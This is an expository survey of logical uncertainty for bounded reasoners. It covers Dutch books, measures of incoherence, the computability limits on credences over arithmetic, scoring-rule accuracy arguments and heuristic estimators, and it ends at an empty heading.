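The statistician I. J. Good took up this problem in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). He allowed probabilities to change through thought alone, and later called such probabilities "evolving" or "dynamic". One of his later examples was a chess program, whose assessment of a position may change as it looks further ahead, even though the position and the rules stay the same.

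Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) describes such a model. When an agent discovers that H entails E, it sets its credence in E given H to 1, then makes its other credences as coherent as it can. The agent aims to be coherent at the end of inquiry and does not have to be logically omniscient before then.

Garber objects that this gives the agent very little guidance. Suppose it has a credence of 0.2 in "H and E", 0.1 in "H and not E", and 0.7 in "not H". When it proves that H entails E, it must reassign the 0.1. The model allows it to move the 0.1 to "H and E", which keeps its credence in H at 0.3, or to "not H", which lowers its credence in H to 0.2. The model also allows it to raise its credence in H by moving both the 0.1 and some of the 0.7 to "H and E".

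### Counting only what the agent has worked out

Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) starts from the problem that the standard theory requires someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking's solution was to apply the rules of probability only to what the agent has worked out.

Pettigrew (2020) explains in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* that the usual Dutch book argument counts a loss as certain if the agent loses at every logically possible world. Hacking instead counts a loss as certain if the agent loses at every personally possible world, meaning every world the agent has not ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. Some of these worlds may be logically impossible.

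In the earlier example, the lock agent sold for 90 cents a ticket that pays $1 if 8,051 is not prime, so it loses ten cents in every logically possible world. But until the agent has found a factor, a world where 8,051 is prime is still personally possible, and there it would keep the 90 cents. The loss is therefore not certain from the agent's point of view, and the bet does not show that the agent is irrational.

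The rules still exclude some credences. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.7 that 8,051 is prime and 0.4 that it is not, and knows that exactly one of the two statements is true. If it buys a ticket on each statement for a total of $1.10, and a ticket pays $1 if its statement is true, the agent loses ten cents in every world it has not ruled out.

Hacking's approach only requires an agent's credences to be consistent with the reasoning it has done, so an agent that has reasoned very little can have almost any credences. For example, an agent that had not noticed that two statements exclude each other could give them probabilities that add up to more than 1.

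### Treating entailment as a separate statement

Garber wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. In 1915, Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Einstein already had a credence of 1 in this evidence, E, so his credence in the theory T given E, cr(T | E), was equal to cr(T). The philosopher Clark Glymour concluded that on the Bayesian account, old evidence could never support a new theory. He considered this consequence absurd.

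Garber replied that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that T entailed E. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as he thought of the theory. Garber proposed adding "T entails E" to the language as a separate statement, with no internal structure that propositional logic could use. The agent can then have a credence between 0 and 1 in it without being incoherent, and can condition on it like any other evidence. A further condition ties the statement to its meaning by requiring an agent who is certain of both T and "T entails E" to be certain of E.

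David Corfield gives a mathematical example in a comment on Yuan's article. Suppose you have worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and you are 50% sure that it is right. A friend tells you that if you set the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but you did not know that your formula gave it. If the formula is right, it must pass this test. Suppose you also had a credence of 0.1, before your friend told you, that the formula was wrong but would pass. Your credence that it would pass was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so your new credence in the formula is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

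Garber also wanted to treat ignorance of logic and ignorance of facts alike. He thought that failing to know the smallest prime above one million was no more irrational than failing to know how many volumes the Library of Congress has. But his agent must still know every tautology of the enlarged language. The model also shows only that Einstein's confidence *could* rise when he discovered the entailment, because other coherent credences would have made it fall, and coherence alone does not favour one set over another.

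### Keeping the set of statements small

In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed defining an agent's probabilities on a small, local set of sentences that excludes those too complex for the agent to consider. The probabilities have to be coherent within this set, but they can ignore logical connections that depend on sentences outside it.

For the lock agent, the set might contain "8,051 is prime", the sentence "p divides 8,051" for each of the first ten primes p, and the conditionals linking these to the first sentence. None of these shows that 8,051 is composite, so a credence of 0.70 that it is prime is coherent within the set. When the agent later divides by 83, it adds a sentence about 83 and revises its credences to fit the larger set.

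This limits omniscience to a manageable set of sentences. An agent with ten basic sentences can check all 1,024 combinations of true and false, but with 100 it would again face 2^100 combinations. The designer also has to decide which sentences to include, and this choice determines which mistakes count as incoherence.

### Ruling out worlds by calculation

Pettigrew extends Hacking's idea from the credences an agent should have at one time to how it should change them. In his model, learning always means ruling out personally possible worlds. Seeing a goat rules out worlds where there is no goat in front of you, and a completed proof rules out worlds where its conclusion is false. In his example, a logic student checks a formula using a truth table with four rows. She can reasonably start out unsure and become more confident each time she writes "true" in the last column.

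The lock agent's calculation fits this model if it starts with 25 worlds. In one of them 8,051 is prime, and in each of the others it has a different smallest prime factor, from 2 to 89. The agent gives a weight of 0.11 to the world where 8,051 is prime, 0.5 to the world where its smallest prime factor is 2, about 0.17 to the world where it is 3, and so on. The first ten divisions rule out worlds with a total weight of 0.842. The world where 8,051 is prime makes up about 70% of the remaining 0.158. The 23rd division leaves only the world where the smallest prime factor is 83, which was the only logically possible world from the start.

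Conditioning can therefore represent learning by thinking, provided that the agent's worlds include impossible ones. But the model does not supply the weights, which in this example came from the frequencies of primes. The agent must also make its credences fit all the worlds it has not ruled out, which may take a lot of computation if there are many.

Pettigrew still holds that an ideal agent, with no limits on computation or storage, should be logically omniscient. To determine when a limited agent deserves criticism for its ignorance, he uses a theorem that Good published in 1967. It states that an agent that chooses by expected value never expects to do worse by getting information before it decides, if getting it uses no resources. A limited agent may therefore have a good reason to stop thinking when further thought would use resources, but has no excuse otherwise.

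Suppose that after ten divisions, somebody offers the lock agent a ticket for 60 cents that pays one dollar if 8,051 is prime. If the agent buys now, it expects to gain 70 − 60 = 10 cents. If it first finds out whether the number is prime, it will buy only if it is, so it expects to gain 0.7 × 40 = 28 cents. Finding out is therefore worth 18 cents. This takes at most 14 more divisions, so the agent should finish the calculation if each division costs one cent. If each costs two cents, the expected cost of finishing is more than 18 cents, so it should not. The same reasoning answers the question about π that Hacking started from, because the decision now includes the cost of computing the digit.

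### One set of credences for all of arithmetic

A designer might prefer a single method that gives a credence to every statement the agent could consider. The philosopher Hilary Putnam required such a system to have a language rich enough for scientific hypotheses and probabilities that are accessible, ideally to a computing machine. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) investigates how far these two requirements are compatible.

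They start with the framework of Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*. Its language contains arithmetic and some empirical vocabulary, such as "toss number n lands heads". A model in this framework is a possible world where the arithmetical symbols have their standard meaning and the only objects are the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Models differ only in the empirical facts. The probabilities satisfy three conditions:

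- **G1:** A statement that is true in every model has probability 1.
- **G2:** If no model makes both A and B true, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B.
- **G3:** The probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has it.

Such probabilities can't be computed, or even defined by a formula of arithmetic. A function is definable in arithmetic if some formula of arithmetic describes it exactly. Every computable function is definable, but so are many that no program can compute, such as the function that gives 1 for programs that eventually stop and 0 for those that run forever. Logicians assign a code number to each sentence, so formulas about numbers can also describe sentences. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the code numbers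 of the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, logicians could use it to construct a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true.

The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose that a formula defines a probability function that satisfies the three conditions.
2. A true sentence of arithmetic is true in every model, so it has probability 1. A false one is false in every model, so it has probability 0.
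3. The formula can therefore be used to define the true sentences of arithmetic as those with probability 1, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

Gaifman and Snir knew about this result and proposed a way around it. In their framework, the probabilities of simple empirical statements without quantifiers ("some" and "all"), such as "toss 50 lands heads and toss 51 does not", determine all the others. They therefore call a probability function definable if a formula defines it for those statements. Mercier and colleagues reply that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic, since the simple statements use only its names for numbers.

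A short program can determine whether 8,051, or any other given number, is prime. The theorem shows a difficulty for a single method that covers every sentence of arithmetic, including those that generalise over all numbers.

### Which assumptions cause the problem

Mercier and colleagues prove that we cannot avoid Tarski's theorem by dropping G3 and keeping the rest, because G1 and G2 already imply G3 if every model contains only the natural numbers. Under that assumption, "some number has the property" is true exactly when 0 has it, or 1 has it, or 2 has it, and so on, so its probability must be the limit that G3 describes.

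Keeping G3 but allowing more models does not help either. Peano's axioms also have non-standard models, which contain extra objects beyond all the ordinary numbers. Suppose G1 and G2 now refer to all models of the axioms. For any particular even number, the axioms settle whether it is the sum of two primes. So if Goldbach's conjecture is true, the probability that one of the first n even numbers is a counterexample is 0 for every n. By G3, the probability that there is any counterexample is also 0. An agent with these credences would be certain of the conjecture even if the axioms did not prove it. Mercier and colleagues extend this reasoning to sentences with any number of quantifiers. They show that every true sentence of arithmetic again has probability 1 and every false one 0, so Tarski's theorem applies as before.

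They then drop both G3 and the restriction on models, and replace truth in every model with provability from Peano's axioms, extended to cover the empirical vocabulary:

- **D1:** A statement that the axioms prove has probability 1.
- **D2:** If the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B.

Some definable functions satisfy these conditions. One construction starts with the set of all theorems and goes through every sentence in a fixed order. It adds each sentence to the set unless the set so far refutes it, in which case it adds the sentence's negation. The final set is consistent and, for each sentence, contains either that sentence or its negation. The function assigns probability 1 to sentences in the set and 0 to all others. Because these probabilities are all 0 or 1, conditioning cannot change them. But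 a weighted average of several such functions, built from different empirical assumptions, also satisfies D1 and D2, and evidence can change its probabilities.

A program can approach these probabilities by guessing. It assumes that the set does not refute a given sentence, then changes its guess if it finds a refutation. For each sentence, the guesses eventually settle on the right value, but the program cannot tell when they have. Mercier and colleagues consider this no more useful in practice than an undefinable function, because nobody knows how far the current guess is from the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. A robot with a ten-second deadline would have no reason to rely on such a guess.

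They also prove that no function satisfying D1 and D2 is computable. If a program could compute one, another program could use it to go through the sentences in order, choosing each sentence or its negation so that all the choices so far had a positive probability of being true together. At least one of the two always qualifies, and the program can find one by computing both probabilities more and more precisely until one is clearly above zero. The choices would form a complete and consistent set of sentences that includes all of Peano's axioms, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a set.

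This last result follows from requiring an agent to be certain of every theorem and to add probabilities whenever the axioms prove that two statements exclude each other. It needs neither G3 nor the restriction to natural numbers. Hacking, Garber, Gaifman and Pettigrew avoid it by relaxing these requirements for statements whose logical connections the agent has not worked out. Mercier and colleagues suggest similar future work that would use impossible worlds and require only that an agent that has learned A and "A implies B" can conclude B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead presents a computable method that covers every sentence of arithmetic but is not fully coherent at any finite time.

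## How incoherent are an agent's probabilities, and what does the incoherence cost?

No computable method can give a credence to every sentence of arithmetic without breaking some rule of probability, so we learn little about how good such a method is by calling it incoherent. The earlier agent with credences of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation is incoherent, and so is an agent with 0.99 in each. But the first agent would lose two cents on the pair of tickets, while the second would lose 98 cents. The size of the guaranteed loss can therefore serve as a measure of incoherence.

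### The largest guaranteed profit

Doubling every bet doubles a bettor's guaranteed profit without changing the agent's credences. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) therefore divides the guaranteed profit by the size of the bets. Its simplest method counts a ticket that pays one dollar as one dollar staked, whatever the ticket's price. An agent's incoherence is then the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked.

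Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A. A bettor sells it half of a ticket that pays one dollar if A is true and half of a ticket that pays one dollar if A is false, so the stakes total one dollar. The agent pays 30 + 25 = 55 cents and gets back 50 cents whether or not A is true. The bettor is therefore guaranteed a profit of five cents, or 0.05 per unit staked. Unequal stakes lower the guaranteed profit. If the bettor sells 0.6 of a ticket on A and 0.4 of a ticket on not-A, the agent pays 56 cents but gets back 60 if A is true, so the bettor loses four cents.

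The figure depends on how we measure the size of the bets. If we count the largest stake instead of the total, the same credences score 0.10. They score 0.09 if we count the most the agent could lose on each ticket, and 0.11 if we count the most the bettor could lose. Two agents' scores can be meaningfully compared only if both use the same method.

With more statements, finding the best bets by hand becomes difficult, but a computer can find them by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a quantity under constraints that contain no squares or products of the unknowns. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use it for this purpose. Let p₁, ..., pₙ be the agent's credences in n statements. For each possible world w, let wᵢ be 1 if statement i is true there and 0 if it is false. The bettor chooses stakes b₁, ..., bₙ, where a positive stake means buying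 a ticket and a negative one means selling. The program makes g as large as possible under two conditions:

- In every possible world w, b₁(w₁ − p₁) + ... + bₙ(wₙ − pₙ) ≥ g.
- The total stake |b₁| + ... + |bₙ| is at most 1.

The largest possible g is the agent's incoherence. In the example, the best stakes are −1/2 and −1/2, which give g = 0.05.

### Distance from the nearest coherent credences

The same number also measures how far the agent's credences are from being coherent. The coherent credences nearest to 0.6 and 0.5 are 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.05 away from the agent's own. In *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, De Bona and Finger (2014) prove that the largest guaranteed profit always equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, where distance means the largest change to any single credence.

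Andrews and Sarkar give a short proof in which the bettor has an opponent who chooses a probability for each world, which determines a set of coherent credences q₁, ..., qₙ. The bettor's expected profit is the sum of the terms bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). By the minimax theorem, the bettor can secure the same amount whoever chooses first. If the opponent chooses first, the bettor's best reply is to stake everything on the statement where qᵢ and pᵢ differ most, and the profit equals that difference. The opponent therefore chooses the coherent credences that minimize the largest difference.

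This measure records only the largest change, so it doesn't show how widespread the incoherence is. De Bona and Finger consider an agent with credences of 0.5 in A, 0.6 in not-A, 0.7 in B and 0.8 in "B and C". The first two should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, and the last should not exceed the credence in B. Each pair scores 0.05 alone, and all four together still score 0.05. The philosopher Julia Staffel suggested limiting each stake separately instead of the total. De Bona and Finger adapt her idea by allowing a stake of up to one dollar on each statement, and they prove that the largest guaranteed profit then equals the smallest total change that makes the credences coherent. By this measure, each pair scores 0.10 and all four together score 0.20.

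An agent can repair a contradictory belief base by finding its minimal conflicts, but another of De Bona and Finger's examples shows that this method can fail for credences. Suppose an agent has credence 0.51 in "A and B", 0.5 in "A and not B", and 0.8 in A. The only minimal conflict is between the first two credences, which add up to 1.01 although their propositions exclude each other. Lowering the 0.51 to 0.5 removes this conflict, but the two credences then imply that A is certain, which contradicts the 0.8. The third credence belongs to no minimal conflict, yet adding it to the original two raises the incoherence score from 0.005 to 0.07.

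### Which worlds count?

The program needs a list of possible worlds, and the choice of list matters most for mathematical statements. If the list contains only logically possible worlds, 8,051 is composite in all of them. After ten correct divisions, the lock agent has a credence of 0.70 that 8,051 is prime, which counts as an incoherence of 0.70. By this measure, the agent's incoherence rises from 0.11 before the first division to 0.89 after the 22nd, then falls to zero when the agent finds the factor 83.

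*Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) nonetheless proposes such rates as a guide for a person's uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Using the rate by itself is a problem, because the lock agent's rate gets worse while the agent reasons well. If the list instead contains every world the agent has not ruled out, as in Hacking's approach, the agent scores zero throughout, provided its credences in "prime" and "not prime" add up to 1. The score then measures whether the agent's credences fit together, not whether it has finished its calculation.

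### Why nobody can check everything

Even when the agent knows how its statements are related, there may be too many worlds to list. With 100 basic statements, the linear program has a condition for each of 2^100 worlds.

There is probably no fast way to check coherence that works in every case. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, studied a problem posed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, which is to decide whether any probability distribution over the worlds matches the probabilities assigned to a given set of statements. This is the same as asking whether the credences are coherent, and it is NP-complete. A computer can quickly verify a "yes" answer given the right evidence, but a fast method for finding the answer would also lead to a fast method for every other problem whose "yes" answers can be verified quickly.

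*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives both halves of the proof:

1. If some distribution produces the m given probabilities, then so does one that gives positive weight to at most m + 1 worlds. Somebody can write this distribution down and a computer can check it, even if there are 2^100 worlds in all.
2. If every given probability is 1, the question is whether all the statements can be true together. This is the ordinary consistency problem, which Cook proved to be as hard as any in NP.

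Probabilities add difficulty of their own. When every statement has the form "p or q", where p and q are basic statements or their negations, a computer can quickly check whether the statements can all be true together. But *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments* reports that testing whether credences in such statements are coherent is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

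These results concern the worst case. De Bona and Finger point out that programs that add worlds only as needed have handled thousands of probabilities. But an agent with a deadline can't count on an easy case, so it needs a check whose running time it can predict.

### Checking small groups

An agent can check its credences in small groups. With 1,000 statements there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and each group has at most eight combinations of true and false. For any fixed group size, the number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of statements.

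*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) connects these checks with betting. If a bettor can combine bets on at most k statements in one book, the most they can guarantee per unit staked is the incoherence of the worst group of up to k statements. This is because a bettor needs to consider only which combinations of truth values the statements in the book can have, so the equality between profit and distance applies to each group separately. An agent whose credences pass every check is therefore safe from bettors limited to small books. Raising k never lowers the guaranteed profit, and when k reaches the total number of statements, the profit per unit staked equals the incoherence of the whole set. The paper has had no outside review, but the proof is short and uses established mathematics.

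Passing every check does not make an agent coherent. Say that two statements differ if exactly one of them is true, and suppose an agent has credence 1 in each of these:

- A and B differ.
- B and C differ.
- A and C differ.

An agent might be certain of each of three statements: A and B have different truth values, B and C do, and A and C do. Any two of these can be true together. For example, the first two are true if A and C are true and B is false. A bettor limited to two of the statements therefore can't guarantee a profit. But if A differs from B and B differs from C, then A and C have the same truth value, so at most two of the three statements can be true. A bettor can sell the agent a ticket on each statement for one dollar, where each ticket pays one dollar if its statement is true. The bettor collects three dollars and pays out at most two, for a guaranteed profit of at least 1/3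 of the amount staked. The nearest coherent credences are 2/3 in each statement.

Checking groups of three would catch this case but would still miss a longer ring of statements. If five statements form a ring and the agent is certain that each differs in truth value from the next, any four of these claims can be true together, but not all five. In a ring of 101, a bettor needs all 101 tickets to guarantee a profit, which is about a cent per dollar bet.

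Small groups are also easy to check only if the agent knows which combinations of truth values are possible. For example, a group may contain only the statement "8,051 is prime", but the agent cannot list its possible truth values without factoring the number. Dragonevskiy avoids this problem by using groups of statements whose logical relations are known in advance, such as a statement and its negation.

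### Pseudo-distributions

Another test combines information about many pairs at once. Let a be 1 if A is true and −1 if it is false, and define b and c the same way for B and C. The product ab is −1 if A and B differ in truth value and 1 if they match, so a credence of 1 that they differ means the expected value of ab is −1.

A pseudo-distribution of degree 2 is a list of expected values for a, b, c and their products in pairs. These values need not come from any real probability distribution. But they have to add up in the usual way, and no expression that is a square, such as (a + b + c)², may have a negative expected value. Every real distribution meets this condition, because a square is never negative. Since a², b² and c² all equal 1,

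(a + b + c)² = 3 + 2(ab + bc + ac).

If the agent is certain that all three pairs differ, the expected value of the right-hand side is 3 − 6 = −3. The agent therefore fails the test, even though every pair of its credences passed the earlier check.

The test is still not exact, because it allows a credence of 3/4 in each of the three claims and the highest coherent value is 2/3. At 3/4, the expected value of each product is −1/2, so the expected value of the square is zero, which the test permits. A pseudo-distribution of degree 4 must also give a non-negative value to the square of 1 + ab + bc + ac, which equals 4 + 4(ab + bc + ac). This condition lowers the limit to exactly 2/3.

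Boaz Barak and David Steurer proposed in 2014 that pseudo-distributions could represent the beliefs of a computationally bounded Bayesian. A computer can search for a pseudo-distribution of fixed degree in polynomial time. An agent that can reason only about squares up to that degree cannot tell a pseudo-distribution from a real one. As with belief levels, each increase in degree allows more reasoning and raises the exponent of the running time.

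The beliefs given by a pseudo-distribution of high degree can still be far from coherent. There are large collections of statements like "an odd number of A, B and C are true" and "an even number of B, D and E are true" for which no world has many more than half of the statements true. Yet some pseudo-distributions of high degree give every statement in such a collection a probability of 1.

### Does coherence improve accuracy?

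An agent that nobody bets against may wonder why it should remove incoherence at all. One answer is that doing so can make its credences more accurate. The Brier score gives each credence a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. If A is true, credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A have a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41. Here are the penalties for those credences and for the nearest coherent ones:

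| Credences in A and not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The coherent credences do better in both cases. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that for any incoherent credences, some coherent credences have a lower total penalty in every possible world. They also prove that no alternative to coherent credences does at least as well in every world.

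The theorem covers every continuous scoring rule that is proper, which means that an agent minimises its expected penalty only by reporting its actual credence. With a credence of 0.6, an agent expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 if it reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if it reports 0.65. A rule that used the absolute distance from the truth would not be proper, because the same agent could lower its expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47 by reporting 0.65. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to some rules that do not add up a separate penalty for each statement.

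For the Brier score, the reason is geometrical. On a graph with the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other, the two possible worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences form the line between them. The agent's credences are at (0.6, 0.5), slightly off the line. Moving them straight to the nearest point on the line brings them closer to every other point on it, including both ends. The penalty is the squared distance from the end that represents the actual world, so it falls whichever world is actual.

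Dragonevskiy applies the same geometry to small groups. If an agent moves to the nearest credences that pass every check up to a given size, its Brier penalty also falls in every world. The argument works for pseudo-distributions too. When the agent that was certain of all three "differ" statements lowers each credence to 3/4, its penalty falls from 1 to 0.69 if two of them are true, and from 3 to 1.69 if none is. An agent can therefore become more accurate by making a partial repair that it has the resources to compute.

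The theorem helps less with a single mathematical statement. If only logically possible worlds count, an agent with a credence of 0.7 that 8,051 is prime would do best to replace it with 0, but it can't know that before it has found a factor. The geometry works for any list of worlds, though, including logically impossible ones. An agent that has not ruled out either answer, and has credences of 0.7 in "prime" and 0.4 in "not prime", can lower its penalty in both worlds by changing its credences to 0.65 and 0.35.

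### When is a partial repair worth making?

Predd and colleagues compare incoherent credences with fully coherent ones. In 2017, De Bona and Staffel argued that moving partway towards coherence also benefits an agent, if it does so in the right way. Suppose the agent moves halfway from 0.6 and 0.5 to the nearest coherent credences, reaching 0.575 and 0.475. Its incoherence halves to 0.025. Its Brier penalty falls by 0.00375 in both worlds, three quarters of the reduction it would get by becoming fully coherent.

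Their argument requires the agent to move in a straight line towards coherent credences that are more accurate in every world. It also requires a convex penalty, meaning that the penalty at any point on the line is no higher than the corresponding weighted average of the penalties at its two ends. Each step then improves accuracy in every world. The guaranteed betting loss also falls along this line, because distance from the coherent credences is convex too.

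Other ways of reducing incoherence carry no such guarantee. An agent that changes its probabilities for A and not-A from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 becomes coherent, but if A is false, its penalty rises from 0.61 to 1.62.

The agent's practical interests may also conflict with its accuracy. Suppose that mistakes about A do ten times as much harm as mistakes about not-A, because more of the agent's decisions depend on its credence in A. If we multiply the penalty for A by ten, changing the credences in A and not-A from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 raises the total penalty from 1.85 to 2.23 if A is true. No change to these two credences lowers both the ordinary and the weighted penalty in every world. An agent can be sure of improving both its accuracy and its decisions only if the scoring rules for the two are sufficiently similar.

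### Coherent but wrong

A coherent agent can be wrong about almost everything. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. No bettor can guarantee a profit against this forecaster, because all the forecasts come true in some possible world. Dragonevskiy makes the same point about a consistent believer in a flat earth.

The accuracy theorem is compatible with this objection. It implies that, for any incoherent credences, *some* coherent credences do better, but the flat-earther's may not be among them. Someone with credence 1 in a false statement and 0 in its negation has a Brier penalty of 2, compared with 0.61 for the incoherent agent with 0.6 and 0.5.

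An agent can also become coherent by giving up its knowledge, for instance by assigning 0.5 to both each statement and its negation. This is a practical risk in training an AI system to be coherent. When Dragonevskiy penalised a small language model for incoherence as well as for wrong answers, two of four training runs produced coherent credences but only chance accuracy on a test of chained comparisons. A later experiment added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known and kept the best version from each run. Eight of its ten runs passed the test for stability.

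## What makes an estimate good when the exact answer is too costly to compute?

Checking credences for coherence does not show whether they are close to the truth. An agent with a deadline needs to know whether the estimate it can compute now is reasonable, even if nobody ever works out the exact answer.

### Estimates from arguments that fall short of proof

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. Without a valid proof, it gives no indication of whether the statement is true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a similar program, called a heuristic estimator, for weaker arguments. It takes a formal expression for some number Y and a set A of arguments about Y, and outputs a best guess at Y, written here as G(Y | A). If Y is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it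 is false, the guess is a probability.

The estimator takes a set of arguments, A, as input and does not search for arguments itself. It always gives an answer, even if A is empty. It takes a set because one argument may raise the estimate and another lower it, whereas a single proof settles a question.

The estimator's main tool is the presumption of independence. If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, it estimates the expected value of XY as the product of the expected values of X and Y.

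Suppose an agent wants to know how many pairs of twin primes (primes x and x + 2) there are below a million. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, the density the lock agent used for its first credence. If the agent presumes that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, the probability of both is about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

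A further argument revises this. If x is odd, then x + 2 is odd too. Independence implies that both are odd a quarter of the time, but in fact they both are half the time, so the estimate should double. Division by 3 has the opposite effect. Independence implies that neither number is a multiple of 3 in 4/9 of cases. In fact this happens only when x leaves a remainder of 2, which is a third of the time. The same argument applies to every prime:

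| Prime considered | Chance that it divides neither number, if independent | Actual chance | Correction | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 6,250 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 12,490 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | 15/16 | 8,780 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | 35/36 | 8,540 |
| All primes | | | 1.32 overall | 8,250 |

The actual number is 8,169. Nobody has proved that the corrected formula stays accurate for larger numbers, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

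The first argument can also fail badly. For pairs of primes x and x + 1, it again gives an estimate of 6,250. Assuming independence a second time then gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. But one of x and x + 1 is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues conclude that an estimator's probabilities cover chance but not the risk that a later argument will overturn the estimate. An agent that relies on the estimator needs some other way to represent that risk.

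They believe that arguments of this kind cover much of mathematics. They sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they had no formal rules to stop them from accepting a bad argument for a conclusion they expected.

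### What a good estimator should do

Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six requirements:

- **Constants:** the estimate of a constant is that constant.
- **Linearity:** the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs:** a proof that Y is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
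- **Irrelevant arguments:** an argument that has no bearing on Y does not change the estimate of Y.
- **Repetition and order:** repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- **Presumption of independence:** the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates unless an argument relates X and Y.

Even linearity excludes some natural methods. Suppose an estimator always chooses the midpoint between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that anyone has proved. Let A and B be two statements so complicated that nobody can prove anything about them. The estimator gives a probability of 1/2 to each of "both are true", "only A is true", "only B is true" and "neither is true". Exactly one of these must hold, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

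"Irrelevant" and "relates" have no precise definition yet, and according to the 2022 paper, no known estimator meets all six requirements. The paper deliberately omits a seventh, that every valid argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. The lock agent example shows that this would be too strict, since the agent's first 22 divisions were all correct but moved its credence away from the truth.

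### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The paper illustrates this by estimating the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5 and the estimate of the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the correct sum.

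The early estimate of 90 was too high by 12, but the estimator had no way to know this. If it had expected the proofs to lower the estimate, it should have lowered it already. The simplest formula for the principle is

G(Y − G(Y | A) | A) = 0.

The expression Y − G(Y | A) is the estimator's error, so the formula means that the estimator, given the same arguments, estimates its own error to be zero.

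The 2024 paper argues for two stronger conditions. Iterated estimation concerns a smaller set of arguments A′ contained in A, and requires that

G(G(Y | A) | A′) = G(Y | A′).

In the example, the estimator's present estimate is 90, so its prediction of its estimate after the first proof should also be 90. The other condition, error orthogonality, requires that the error also be uncorrelated with the estimator's estimates of other quantities. If the estimator tended to underestimate Y whenever its estimate of X was high, it could improve its estimate of Y by adding a small multiple of its estimate of X.

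These conditions are hard to turn into a useful test. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation with a special rule that returns its current estimate of Y, however bad, whenever it has to estimate an expression of the form G(Y | A). And since a good estimator would be a complicated program, it may be difficult to work out what it would estimate about its own output.

Christiano and colleagues therefore try a version that refers only to actual errors, which must average zero over a known range of problems and be uncorrelated with some chosen predictors. Meeting these conditions can take too much computation. They prove that finding even a linear estimator that meets them is #P-hard when the quantity to estimate is the expected product of several normally distributed variables that may be correlated. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a formula of propositional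 logic true. An approximate version is feasible under certain assumptions about the predictors.

A heuristic estimator represents a belief state. The set A records what the agent has worked out, and G uses it to estimate any expression. This resembles algorithmic knowledge, except that the procedure returns a number instead of "yes" or "don't know". No general G that meets the requirements is known yet.

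### Can an estimator match random sampling?

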